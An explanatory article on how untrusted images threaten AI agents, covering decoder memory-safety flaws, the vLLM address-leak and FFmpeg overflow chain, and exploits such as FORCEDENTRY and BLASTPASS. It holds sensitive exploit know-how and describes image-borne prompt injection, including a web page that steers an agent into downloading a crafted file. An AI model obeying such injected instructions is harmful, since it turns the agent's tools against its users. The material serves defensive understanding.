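# Security risks from untrusted image inputs to AI agents

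## How can a picture file make a computer run an attacker's code?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user through tools, such as a browser, a file store or a code runner. Agents handle many images, including photographs that users upload, pictures on web pages and scans inside PDFs. The agent's model can't read an image file directly, so ordinary software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels that the model can process.

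An attacker can aim an image at the software that unpacks it or at the model. The file may exploit a programming error in the software and take over the machine that runs it, or the picture may contain written instructions that the model follows as though the user had typed them. Attacks on the unpacking software are much older than AI agents, and they work the same way whether the software serves an agent, a phone or a web browser. Kivinen (2022) reviewed the draft standard for the WebP image format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The review proposed text saying that graphics libraries are very important to security because so many applications take in images, and noted that the draft had omitted it.

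### What the file contains

A 12-megapixel photograph takes up about 36 million bytes uncompressed, so cameras and websites store a compressed version. A decoder is the code that turns an encoded image, audio or video file back into pixels or samples. It is one kind of parser, which is code that reads a file's structure and acts on what it finds there.

A PNG file, a common format for screenshots, contains several kinds of data for a program to read. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) defines the file as eight fixed bytes that mark it as a PNG, followed by "chunks", each with a length, a four-letter type, some data and a check value. The header chunk comes first and holds four bytes for the width, four for the height, and five single bytes for properties such as colour type and compression method. One or more data chunks hold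 the compressed pixels, and optional chunks can carry colour profiles, text, animation and camera metadata. IETF's *RFC 9649* also allows a WebP file to hold transparency information, a colour profile and metadata alongside its still image or animation.

Whoever made the file chose all of these numbers. A PNG header can give any width up to 2,147,483,647 pixels, whether or not the file contains that many. The check values catch accidental damage in transit, but they don't help much against forgery, because someone who forges a header can use the published formula to calculate a matching check value.

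So the decoder has to check each number against the rest of the file and the available memory, or else act on it blindly. Adler and colleagues point out that errors in the compressed data can make a decompressor write too much. They also note that camera metadata contains offsets ("the next item is at byte 900"), and that the standard for this metadata never expressly requires an offset to land inside the file. A very large chunk might make a "poorly written decoder" overflow its memory, they add, while a properly written one will cope. The format's safety therefore depends on programmers getting every check right.

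Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for engineers on the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, describes turning a stream of bytes into a structured object as hard to do correctly and safely. It says the risk rises whenever code branches on the values of the bytes it is processing, which an image decoder does almost continuously.

### Why C and C++ let it happen

Decoding has to be fast because each of those 36 million bytes goes through several steps of arithmetic, and a web page may have dozens of images. So programmers have mostly written decoders in C or C++, which compile to fast machine code and leave the programmer to manage memory. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) note that browsers, office suites and PDF viewers are written in the same two languages, which offer fine-grained control over memory.

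The same control is what causes the trouble. Suppose a C program has a 400-byte buffer (a block of memory for holding some data) and tries to write to the 500th byte. Nothing in the language stops it. The processor works out where byte 500 would be and stores the value there, on top of whatever the program was keeping in that spot. A programming error that lets a program read or write memory outside the area meant for the data is a memory-safety flaw. These flaws are common: Chromium cites a Microsoft estimate that they make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security updates address each year. Of 130 public critical-severity bugs in Chromium itself as of March 2019, only about five were not obviously memory corruption. (Both figures cover all kinds of code, and neither is recent.)

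Researchers have built tools that make compilers insert the missing checks, but the checks slow programs down. *SoK*, a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, reports that one such tool, SoftBound, adds 67% to running time on average. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues also found that protections adding more than roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted.

### One image, worked through

Take an invented image whose header gives a width of 65,536 pixels and a height of 16,385. The decoder uses 4 bytes per pixel, for red, green, blue and transparency. Both dimensions are legal in a PNG. Before decoding, the program needs to reserve enough memory for the result:

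- One row takes 65,536 × 4 = 262,144 bytes.
- The whole image takes 262,144 × 16,385 = 4,295,229,440 bytes.
- The program keeps the total in a 32-bit counter, which can hold 4,294,967,296 different values (0 to 4,294,967,295) and then starts again from 0, like a car's odometer.
- The counter therefore ends up at 4,295,229,440 − 4,294,967,296 = 262,144.

The program allocates 262,144 bytes, exactly enough for one row, without an error. The decoding loop uses the height in the header, so it writes the first row into the buffer and tries to write the other 16,384 rows into the memory after it.

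The result is a heap overflow, in which the program writes past the end of a block of memory it reserved from the heap, the pool of memory it draws on while running. Such errors are a standard item in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Its entry *CWE-190* opens with an example from image-processing code. The program multiplies the number of images by the size of each, the product wraps round, and the program reserves far too little memory for its table. The entry's list of real cases also includes an error caused by a large width and height. Rutgers University teaching material describes a decoder in Apple's software that sized its buffer from dimensions in the file.

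The bug is easy to fix once someone spots it. The programmer can do the multiplication in a 64-bit counter, or divide first to find the maximum number of rows. Here, 4,294,967,295 ÷ 262,144 gives 16,383 whole rows, so the decoder should refuse any taller image of that width. But a decoder contains many such calculations, for the main picture, tiles, palettes, thumbnails and animation frames, and one missed check can be enough for an attack.

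### From overwritten memory to running code

Most overflows just crash the program, as MITRE's *CWE-122* notes, and the invented image would probably do the same. Its four gigabytes of pixels would soon run into memory that the operating system had never given to the program, and the operating system would shut the program down. For the operator of an agent, that is an outage, which is much less serious than a takeover. To run their own code, an attacker needs a write that stops before it crashes the program and that overwrites data that helps the attacker take control.

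The result of the overflow therefore depends on what lies next to the buffer. A heap holds unrelated blocks side by side, such as other images, text and the program's own records. Some of those records contain function pointers, which are addresses of code that the program will run later. C++ programs have many of them, because objects generally use them to find their methods, and C programs usually have a table of them somewhere in memory. If the overflow overwrites a function pointer, the new bytes come from pixels the attacker chose. When the program next uses that pointer, it jumps to the address those bytes specify.

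From that moment the attacker's commands run with all the permissions of the program that was decoding the picture. If the attacker can reach the machine only over a network, this is called remote code execution, and sending a picture can be enough to reach it. Szekeres and colleagues describe another kind of attack, called "data-only", which leaves every code pointer unchanged and instead alters an ordinary value, such as the one that records whether the current user is an administrator.

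To redirect a pointer, the attacker has to know an address to put in it. Exploits used to include their own machine code as data and jump to that. Processors now let the operating system mark data memory as non-executable, so attackers mostly string together fragments of code that the program has already loaded. They need to know where those fragments are, and a wrong address usually causes a crash.

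Operating systems take advantage of this with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places code and data at unpredictable memory addresses to make exploits harder. *Oreo* (2024), a paper on hardening ASLR, describes the method as shifting a region of memory by a secret offset. On 64-bit x86 Linux, the usual default for ordinary programs is 28 bits of randomness, which gives about 268 million possible positions. Finding the right one by trial and error is impractical if each wrong guess crashes the target.

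Attackers therefore try to make the program reveal an address. One way is an out-of-bounds read, where the program reads past the end of a block of memory, which can crash it or reveal secrets. Some PNGs store a palette of up to 256 colours, and each pixel is a number that picks a colour from it. If the palette has 16 entries and a pixel's number is 200, a decoder that doesn't check the number reads memory past the end of the palette and uses those bytes as the pixel's colour. Anyone who gets the finished picture back, say as a thumbnail, also gets those bytes. The current PNG specification requires decoders to show such pixels as opaque black. Attackers have leaked memory through colours in practice. One of the exploits that Szekeres and colleagues list, against Internet Explorer in 2012, read out its leaked address as an RGB value.

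A single leaked address can be enough to locate everything in a library, because ASLR moves the library as one piece and leaves the distances inside it unchanged. Suppose a function always sits 5,000 bytes from the start of its library. If a leaked pointer to that function is 905,000, the library starts at 900,000, and the attacker can find everything else in it by addition. *Detile* (2020), a paper on leaks in browser scripting engines, also assumes that an attacker who can read a program's memory can learn where its modules begin.

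Szekeres and colleagues wrote in 2013 that getting the leaked value back out of a server was very challenging, whereas in a browser the attacker's own script could read it on the spot. It has since proved rather easy with vLLM, an inference server (the software that receives requests, prepares their inputs and runs a model on them). When somebody sent vLLM an invalid image, the error message that came back included a heap address, so no out-of-bounds read was necessary, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The leak cut the number of guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could then combine it with a heap overflow in a JPEG 2000 image decoder to run code remotely. The first repair removed addresses from some of vLLM's error messages but missed others, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236*, an advisory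 from June 2026.

The labels in those titles are CVEs, public catalogue numbers for individual known vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a flaw with no fix available yet. An n-day is a flaw whose fix is public but not installed everywhere, which makes it attractive to attackers because they can study the fix to find the flaw. The vLLM leak became an n-day when version 0.14.1 was released. Red Hat, which ships vLLM in its own products, was still adding advisories to the NVD entry at the end of June.

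### Attacking the decoder and attacking the model

Everything described so far happens before the model receives any pixels. People also use "malicious image" for a picture that contains instructions, such as a screenshot with a line of small print telling the agent to forward the user's email. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text or images from an untrusted source as instructions. In this kind of attack, the decoder works correctly and delivers the pixels the attacker drew.

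| | Exploit in the file's bytes | Instructions in the pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | The decoder reads or writes outside its buffer | The model acts on text that it should only have read |
| What the picture has to show | Nothing in particular; it may not even open | Something the model can make out |
| What the attacker gains | The permissions of the program that decodes the file | The use of the agent's tools |
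| Effect of training the model to be more suspicious | None | Some |

Converting an image to plain pixels and saving them as a new file should remove an exploit in the original file's bytes, because the new file keeps none of the old structure. Written instructions generally remain, because they are part of the picture. Chromium recommends this kind of conversion for PNGs, provided that a program with few permissions does it, because the converter has to decode the dangerous file first and the exploit may compromise it.

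Each problem has its own rule of thumb. Chromium's engineers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, notes that this closely resembles Willison's earlier "lethal trifecta" for agents, which consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Following either rule addresses only one of the problems. An agent can still obey a sentence in a screenshot even if its decoders have no memory-safety flaws, and a heap overflow in a decoder is just as exploitable when the agent has no private data and no way to send anything out, because the agent still has to decode the picture.

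## Where does an AI agent decode files that strangers made?

The software around an agent often decodes the same picture several times, on machines with different owners. If a customer sends a shop's support agent a photo of a broken kettle, the customer's phone decodes it to show a preview. The shop's web server may decode it again to shrink it, and the company that runs the model then decodes the result to get the pixels. Anyone can write to the shop, so an attacker can send a malicious file by the same route.

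If the web server saves the shrunken picture as a new file, the model's operator receives bytes that the shop's own software wrote, so only the web server is at risk. If it forwards the original instead, every machine on the route decodes the attacker's bytes. Finding where an agent is exposed therefore requires tracing the original file and listing each program that opens it.

### The programs that do the decoding

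A handful of programs do most of this work:

- Pillow is the usual image library for Python, the language of most AI software. Python checks its own memory accesses, but Pillow leaves the heavy decoding to C code.
- OpenCV is a C++ library for computer vision. Document tools use it to clean up scans, and some inference servers use it to pull frames out of videos.
- FFmpeg is a very large collection of audio and video decoders, mostly in C. Many other programs contain a copy of it, including OpenCV's usual Python package.
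- ImageMagick converts between a great many image formats, and web applications commonly use it to resize uploads.
- Thumbnailers are the small programs that make previews for file managers, mail services and chat applications. They often run before anyone opens the file.

Pillow and ImageMagick generally pick a decoder from the file's opening bytes, so a file whose name ends in ".jpg" won't necessarily go to the JPEG decoder. In effect, the sender chooses which decoder runs, including old and obscure ones. Programmers can limit that choice by giving Pillow a short list of permitted formats. A service that expects phone photos and screenshots loses little by accepting only the formats those use.

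### Four routes to the model

A user's upload usually goes through the application first. The application's server may resize the image with Pillow or ImageMagick, and the inference server then decodes the image it receives. If the model is hosted, this last step runs on the provider's machines, but if the model runs on the user's own computer, every step happens there.

Many model services also accept a web address in place of a file. The server that runs the model then downloads and decodes the original file itself, with no application in between to convert it. vLLM accepts downloads of up to 256 megabytes by default, according to *Security*, its guide for operators. The guide recommends a list of permitted domains, mainly to stop people from pointing the server at addresses inside the operator's own network. vLLM has had a vulnerability of that kind (NVD, *CVE-2026-24779*). Such a list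 gives less protection against maliciously crafted files. The guide's example permits Wikimedia's upload server and GitHub, which both host files uploaded by the public.

Email attachments take a longer path to the inference server, and several programs may decode them on the way. The mail service may make a preview on its own servers. The agent's mail tool then downloads the original, and if it saves the file to a desktop computer, a thumbnailer or search indexer may also read it. A scan inside a PDF also goes through a document reader, which has its own decoders.

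Tool results are the most varied route, because the agent can write its own decoding program. For example, an agent asked to measure something in a satellite image may write a short Python script that opens the file with Pillow or OpenCV. The vulnerable code then runs wherever the operator hosts the agent's code runner. vLLM's guide describes a demonstration Python tool that runs in a Docker container (a packaged environment partly separate from the rest of the machine) and warns that the container has no network isolation by default.

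| Where the picture comes from | What usually decodes it | Whose machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload in a chat | Thumbnailer, then Pillow or ImageMagick, then the inference server | The user's, the application operator's, the model operator's |
| Web address in a request | The inference server | The model operator's |
| Email attachment | Mail previewer, document tools, then the inference server | The mail provider's, the agent operator's, the model operator's |
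| File that the agent opens with its own code | Pillow, OpenCV or ImageMagick in the code runner | Whoever hosts the code runner |
| Picture on a web page | The browser | Whoever hosts the browser |

Companies that run closed models seldom publish which decoders they use, so the table is most reliable for open software such as vLLM.

### Why a screenshot is a safe file

Agents that operate a browser often view pages through screenshots. The browser or operating system encodes the pixels on the screen as a new PNG or JPEG. The encoder sets the width, height, chunk lengths and other fields that an attacker would want to falsify, so the web page controls the colours of the pixels but not the structure of the file. The inference server therefore decodes a well-formed file from a program that can reasonably be trusted.

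By the time an agent takes a screenshot of a web page, the browser has already decoded every picture on the page, along with its fonts, scripts and video. An exploit in any of them would already have attacked the browser. Screenshots therefore protect the inference server but leave the browser as exposed as before. The server's protection also depends on the browser staying intact, because an attacker who has taken over the machine that makes the screenshots can send any file and label it a screenshot.

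Screenshots don't protect an agent against prompt injection. They do protect it against crafted files, but not once it saves the original picture, because that file still has the structure its author gave it. An agent might save the original if, for instance, the screenshot was too blurry to read.

### What changes when an agent replaces a person

People use some judgement before they open a file, and may leave it alone if they don't know the sender or if it is an invoice from a company they never bought from. An agent that sorts a mailbox opens the attachments as part of its job. Phones have also long decoded pictures in messages automatically, before the owner touches them. Agents extend this practice to attachments, downloads and links, which people used to choose whether to open.

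Agents also open far more files than people do. A clerk might look at fifty supplier documents in a day, while an agent can go through ten thousand overnight, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. Failed attempts also attract less attention. Most people give up on a picture after it crashes their viewer twice, but when a server program crashes, a supervisor program usually restarts it within seconds or minutes, and it then accepts the next file from the same sender.

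An attacker can also influence which files the agent fetches. For example, they might write on a web page that the full-resolution version of an image is at another address. An agent that follows this prompt injection will download a file that no user mentioned, and the file can contain an exploit for the image decoder. The model needs to be only slightly susceptible to prompt injection for this to work, because following a link to a larger picture looks like an ordinary part of the task.

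### What a compromised decoder can reach

The damage from an exploit depends on what else the decoding process can read, write and contact. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes agents as systems that keep memory across sessions and call privileged tools such as browsers, file systems, code interpreters and payment services. If the decoder runs in the same process as the agent's control program, an attacker may find the access tokens for those tools in that process's memory. The attacker may also be able to edit the agent's stored memory, adding false information that remains after a restart.

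An inference server handles the prompts and pictures of everyone using it at the time, though it usually holds no user's mail password. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) notes that machines serving vision models typically run with broad cloud permissions that cover stored models and training data and often give access to other accounts. Databases for caching prompts and metering use are commonly on the same network.

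Parts of vLLM have little protection against an attacker who is already inside the system. According to its guide, servers working together on one model communicate insecurely by default, and the underlying PyTorch messages are unencrypted and need no authorisation. vLLM also loads files from its cache directories without verifying them cryptographically, and some of the file formats can contain executable code. An intruder who can write to those directories might regain control after a restart.

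An attacker who controls the inference server can probably reach the users' accounts as well, indirectly. When the server returns a request to send an email or run a program, the agent's software carries it out with the agent's own credentials. The attacker can write such requests, and so use the mail token without stealing it. This is harder if the agent asks its user to approve each action.

### The vLLM flaw of February 2026

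CVE-2026-22778, the combination of address leak and heap overflow in vLLM, is the best-documented case of a decoder flaw that exposed an AI inference server to takeover. NVD's short description mentions an invalid image and a JPEG 2000 decoder, which makes it sound as though a picture were enough. The full advisory, OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*, shows that the leak takes an image and the overflow takes a video. (OSV is a database of flaws in open-source software.)

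The leak came from an error message. When Pillow can't recognise a file, its error message names the file. vLLM keeps incoming images in memory, where they have no file name, so the message instead contained Python's default description of the object, which includes its memory address. vLLM then sent the whole message back to whoever made the request.

The leaked address lay at a fairly predictable distance from the system's standard C library, which contains functions that an attacker can use. About 8 guesses could therefore replace 4 billion. At one guess a minute, the attacker needs about eight minutes instead of some 7,600 years.

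The overflow was in the copy of FFmpeg that comes with OpenCV. JPEG 2000 files can store a picture as one layer of brightness and two layers of colour. The colour layers often have half the width and half the height, so each needs a quarter as much memory. A field in the file identifies each layer, and FFmpeg's decoder relied on it without checking that each layer would fit the memory set aside for it. A file with the labels swapped could make the decoder write the full-size brightness layer into a quarter-size block, so three of every four bytes landed outside it.

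OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* points out that the attacker also sets the picture's dimensions, and so controls the length of the write. A short write can replace a function pointer without crashing the server. Limits on picture size wouldn't have helped, since the example frame in OSV's advisory has only 9,600 pixels.

A still picture can't trigger this overflow because vLLM sends images and videos to different software. Images go to Pillow, which uses a separate JPEG 2000 decoder. Videos go to OpenCV, which passes them to FFmpeg, and a video can consist of JPEG 2000 frames. According to OSV, servers without a video model are not affected. Those servers would presumably still have leaked memory addresses, but an attacker could not have used them in this chain.

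The advisory is less clear about which decoder had the flaw. Its diagram of the attack names OpenJPEG, a separate JPEG 2000 library, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) places the flaw in FFmpeg's own JPEG 2000 code. MITRE's version is very likely right, because Red Hat lists the vLLM attack as dependent on the FFmpeg flaw. If so, updating OpenJPEG alone would not have fixed the problem.

### Who was exposed

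The affected vLLM versions run from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Red Hat's *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support* records that vLLM switched its video library from decord to OpenCV, which is probably why the range starts at 0.8.3.

A default installation of vLLM requires no password or key, so anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could attack it. Setting an API key didn't prevent this, because the key protects only certain groups of addresses on the server. One of the unprotected addresses, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, offers the same functions as the protected ones. According to OSV, the attack worked through that address before any check of the key. vLLM's guide advises operators not to rely on the key alone and to put a separate gateway in front of the server that allows access only to the addresses they mean to offer.

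OX Security refers to millions of servers in its headline, but the figure in its text is more than three million downloads a month. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and many installations serve only text or still images. Far fewer servers surely had a video model, an affected version and an open network connection, though nobody seems to have published a count.

### What the fix changed

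vLLM's developers did two things in version 0.14.1. They stripped memory addresses out of error messages before sending them, and they moved to a newer release of OpenCV that was supposed to contain a repaired FFmpeg. Both halves turned out to have problems.

The server cleaned error messages in only some of its replies. According to the advisory for the second leak, CVE-2026-54236, a developer added the cleaning function on 9 January 2026. Six days later, another change added a new way to send requests, modelled on Anthropic's interface, that didn't use the function. Streaming replies and live speech recognition had the same gap, which version 0.23.1rc0 closed. With the overflow repaired, such a leak does little harm by itself. It scores a medium 5.3 on the ten-point severity scale, compared with 9.8 for the original chain.

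The overflow may not have been repaired for everyone, though. According to a bug report on GitHub, which hosts OpenCV's code, the ready-made Python packages of OpenCV 4.13.0.92 contained FFmpeg 5.1. The build instructions had specified FFmpeg 8.0.1 since 6 January, and the reporter suspected that the build machines had reused an old stored build image. OpenCV's *Releases* dates 4.13.0.92 to 3 February, the day after the vLLM advisory came out, and lists 4.13.0.90, from 15 January, as the previous version.

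MITRE's record lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. These dates suggest that an operator who installed vLLM 0.14.1 in the usual way may have received an OpenCV package that still had the overflow. The version number alone can't confirm this, because maintainers sometimes backport a fix, copying it from a new version of a library into an older one. Backporting this fix wasn't trivial, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) marks three older releases of the operating system "backport too intrusive". An operator can check which FFmpeg version the installed package contains and whether it includes the fix.

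Someone reported the FFmpeg flaw on 4 August 2025, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, and it became public on 8 September, 147 days before the vLLM advisory. Throughout those 147 days, it was an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability, in the copy of FFmpeg that OpenCV shipped. Operators of vLLM who followed only vLLM's own announcements had no particular reason to think that a bug in a video tool affected them.

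Some projects can avoid the problem by leaving FFmpeg out. Unstructured, which makes software for extracting text from documents, replaced the standard OpenCV packages in its containers with a version built without FFmpeg. This removed 14 catalogued FFmpeg flaws, according to *feat*, the company's note on the change. Unstructured lost nothing it needed, because reading documents doesn't require video. A server for video models would need another way to decode video before it could drop FFmpeg.

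### Other decoding flaws in AI servers

The other published flaws of this sort from 2025 and 2026 are milder. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, didn't check that the data in a request was an image before passing it to a helper function. If the data was bad, the function could return an empty address, and Ollama crashed when it tried to use that address. The model then stays unavailable until someone restarts the service, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15514*. NVD's *CVE-2025-15514 Detail* lists versions 0.11.5-rc0 to 0.13.5 as affected.

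vLLM had a flaw in the way it counted video frames. It normally takes 32 frames from a video, but it didn't apply that limit when a request contained the frames as a series of separate JPEGs. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in its packages, describes how a single request with thousands of frames could use up the server's memory. In full high definition, 32 frames take about 200 megabytes uncompressed, and 10,000 take about 62 gigabytes. Version 0.19.0 added the missing limit.

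A third flaw could give the model a different picture from the one a person would see, without corrupting or crashing anything. GitLab (2026) reports that vLLM ignored the rotation setting in a photo's metadata and mishandled some transparent PNGs.

None of these three flaws lets an attacker run code. The vLLM video chain did only because a bundled library happened to contain a serious overflow. Still, the mild flaws show how little some of this software checked its inputs. Ollama, for example, treated a file as an image because the request called it one.

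### Have attackers used any of them?

There is no public evidence that anyone has taken over an AI inference server in a real attack through a flaw in media decoding, though researchers have shown that the attack on vLLM could work. The CVE record for the vLLM chain listed exploitation as "none" on 3 February 2026, the day after publication. Orca Security also found no confirmed reports of exploitation, and noted that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, although technical details were public.

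The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring. A failed attempt looks like an ordinary crash, and a successful one might also go unnoticed because, as Sysdig observes, companies often deploy model servers outside their normal security reviews.

Attackers are interested in the software. In April 2026, Sysdig's researchers put online a decoy copy of LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory whose image loader would fetch from any address it received. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories, although no ready-made exploit was public. Over eight minutes, the intruder used the image loader to look for cloud credentials and internal databases. The attack exploited the way the server fetched images rather than a faulty decoder, but a crafted file would arrive through the same image field.

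## Which image-decoder flaws have been used in attacks, and how did they work?

Nearly all confirmed attacks through image decoders have hit phones and personal computers. A flaw counts as exploited if somebody has used it against real victims, and as demonstrated if researchers have only built a working attack and tried it on their own devices. News reports often fail to distinguish the two. Of the two most famous early cases, one was exploited and the other was only demonstrated.

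In September 2004 Microsoft fixed a flaw in GDI+, the component that drew pictures for Windows XP, Office and many other programs. A JPEG can contain text comments, and each comment starts with its length. That length includes the two bytes that hold it, so GDI+ subtracted 2 to find how much text followed. If the stated length was below 2, the result wrapped round to about four billion, and GDI+ copied far more data than it had room for. Within two weeks someone had posted JPEGs to Usenet newsgroups that tried to install remote-control software on viewers' computers. The attack doesn't seem to have spread far. Microsoft had to repair a long list of products, because many contained their own copy of GDI+.

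Researchers demonstrated flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library, that may never have been used in an attack. In July 2015 the security company Zimperium announced that a video in a multimedia message (MMS) could trigger them, on some phones before the owner opened the message. Several were arithmetic errors that made the library reserve too little memory. Zimperium estimated that about 950 million devices were vulnerable, but in 2017 the head of Android security said Google still hadn't confirmed any attacks on users.

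A demonstration can still show what attackers will target next. Jurczyk (2020), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, demonstrated an attack on Samsung's then-newest flagship phones that also arrived by MMS and needed no tap from the owner. It exploited flaws in a little-known Samsung image codec. Jurczyk got the idea from picture-processing bugs that a colleague had reported in Samsung phones in 2015. By 2024, spyware operators were attacking Samsung's image code too.

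### FORCEDENTRY

In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) describes 31 files with names ending in ".gif" that the group later found in a backup of the phone. The files had arrived just before the infection. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny Photoshop file, which crashed a background process on the phone, and the other four were PDFs.

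Two traces pointed to NSO Group. The spyware deleted its records incompletely, in a way that Citizen Lab had seen only with Pegasus. It also used a process name from a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist, a detail the researchers had never published. Marczak and colleagues believe the exploit had been in use since at least February 2021. Bahraini activists and dissidents were also among its victims, according to The Record's *Bahraini activists targeted with new iOS zero-click exploit*. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix for CVE-2021-30860 six days later.

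NSO Group's exploit reached victims through a feature that made animated GIFs in Apple's iMessage repeat forever. A background process edited each GIF before the phone showed the message. According to Beer and Groß of Project Zero, who analysed the exploit, the programmers probably meant to copy the file and change its loop setting, but the process decoded the whole picture and drew it again. It recognised GIFs by their file name but chose a decoder by their contents, so a stranger who knew only a phone number could send a file to any of more than 20 decoders. NSO Group chose the PDF decoder and targeted its code for a compression method called JBIG2.

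JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s, and office scanners used it to shrink black-and-white pages of text. A page has many letters "e" that look almost the same, so the file stores one picture of an "e" and a list of the places where it belongs. The decoder gathers these letter pictures from several dictionaries in the file into a single list. Apple's decoder, which came from the open-source program Xpdf, calculated the memory for this list by adding up the dictionaries' sizes in a 32-bit counter. A crafted file could make the total wrap round to a small number, as in the invented image with 16,385 rows, so the decoder reserved far too little memory for the entries it then copied in.

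The decoder would normally have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed. The attackers prevented this by arranging memory so that the overflow damaged the list the decoder was reading its dictionaries from. After a few writes, the decoder no longer identified the remaining entries as dictionaries, so it skipped them and stopped copying.

By then the overflow had also replaced the page's recorded height with a huge number. The decoder checks each drawing command against that height to keep it on the page, so commands in the file could then read and change memory far outside the picture.

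The attackers still had to get past ASLR, but they had no script to do the calculations and nothing on the phone would send them a leaked address. NSO Group's developers got round this with a second feature of JBIG2. To correct small differences between letters, the format can combine two areas of pixels bit by bit, using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. AND gives 1 if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if they differ.

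Those operations are enough to do arithmetic. To add two bits, XOR gives the digit and AND gives the carry. For 1 + 1, XOR gives 0 and AND gives 1, which makes binary 10, or 2. Chaining these steps adds longer numbers. An AND followed by an XOR with 1 makes NAND, from which engineers can build any digital circuit. The file contained over 70,000 drawing commands that formed a small computer, with registers to hold numbers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. The decoder ran this computer while unpacking the file's data as a scanned page, and the circuit searched the phone's memory and calculated the addresses that the next stage needed. Beer and Groß rank the exploit among "the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen".

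The attack then escaped the sandbox around the background process, as Beer and Groß (2022) explain in a second article. Apple fixed the overflow in iOS 14.8. In iOS 15, it moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, a stricter sandbox for incoming messages. For phones still on iOS 14, it reduced the number of formats the old process accepted.

### The libwebp flaw

Two years later, Citizen Lab found another NSO Group exploit, on the phone of an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. The exploit took over iPhones running the newest software without any action by the owner, according to Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023), which gave the exploit its name. The malicious images came in a PassKit attachment, the type of file that holds a boarding pass or ticket for Apple's Wallet. Citizen Lab and Apple both believed that Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off riskier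 features, would have blocked the exploit.

The error was in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, in the part that handles lossless pictures. These use Huffman coding, which gives frequent values short codes and rare values long ones. The codes follow one another in the file with no separators, so no code may be the beginning of another. A set of codes is complete if every possible sequence of bits leads to some value, and incomplete if some sequences lead nowhere. For an invented picture with four colours, the two kinds might look like this:

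| Colour | Complete set | Share of all bit sequences | Incomplete set | Share of all bit sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Grey | 10 | 1/4 | 100 | 1/8 |
| Blue | 110 | 1/8 | 101 | 1/8 |
| Red | 111 | 1/8 | 110 | 1/8 |
| No colour | none | 0 | 111 | 1/8 |

Half of all bit sequences start with 0, a quarter with 10, and so on. These shares add up to 1 for the complete set of codes but only 7/8 for the incomplete set, where no colour has a code that begins with 111.

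A decoder could read such codes one bit at a time, but it's faster to look up several bits at once in a table. libwebp uses a main table for the first few bits and second tables for codes that are too long for the main one. In a miniature version, the main table covers one bit, so it has two entries. The entry for 0 is white, and the entry for 1 leads to a second table. With the complete set, the second table has to cover the next two bits, so it has four entries. Grey fills two of them because either bit may follow its code. That makes six entries, and no complete set for four colours needs more, so a programmer might reserve space for exactly six.

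If the format allows codes of up to four bits, the routine that builds the tables leaves room for possible four-bit codes starting with 111, which is still unused in the incomplete set. Its second table then covers three more bits instead of two and has eight entries. This brings the total to ten, and the last four entries lie outside the memory the program reserved.

In libwebp, the main table covers eight bits, and codes can be up to 15 bits long. Its developers had calculated the largest tables that any valid set of codes could need and sized the buffer to fit them. But the library checked whether a set was valid only after filling the tables, so an invalid set could make it write past the end of the buffer before it rejected the file.

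The official NVD entry *CVE-2023-5129*, since withdrawn as a duplicate, instead attributed the flaw to table sizes that omitted the second tables. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, an analysis by the former Project Zero head Ben Hawkes and a collaborator, is more convincing. It reproduced the sizes with a known tool and checked every valid set of codes for the smallest of the five tables, and none needed more space than the library had set aside. The sizes were right for valid codes, and the mistake was to use codes before checking that they were valid.

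Google's fix runs the table-building routine once without writing anything, so an invalid set fails before it can do damage. In the note on the change, the developer wrote about enlarging the table for unusual but valid files. Isosceles found no such files and concluded that the fix works "almost by accident", by rejecting the invalid ones.

### How BLASTPASS used so small an overflow

This overflow let the attackers do much less than the one in JBIG2. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) is based on samples of the attack and crash logs from failed attempts. In those samples, the overflow wrote a single four-byte value at a fixed distance past the buffer, and the attackers had almost no control over that value. The decoder then rejected the image and stopped reading it, so it couldn't run anything like the JBIG2 computer.

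The Wallet pass got around this by including two pictures. The first, the WebP, was 5.5 megabytes long, though its picture data took up only about a kilobyte. Nearly all the rest was camera metadata, which caused about half a million memory allocations and so arranged the phone's memory as the attackers wanted. The four-byte write then changed the recorded size of a neighbouring memory block, which let blocks overlap. The WebP failed to decode, but the phone went on to process the second picture, whose metadata landed in the overlap and altered a pointer there.

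The attackers had bypassed ASLR in advance. The pass contained the correct memory addresses for the target phone, so they must have leaked them by some other route. Beer suspects they used HomeKit, Apple's system for smart-home devices, because earlier cases showed a lot of unexplained HomeKit traffic.

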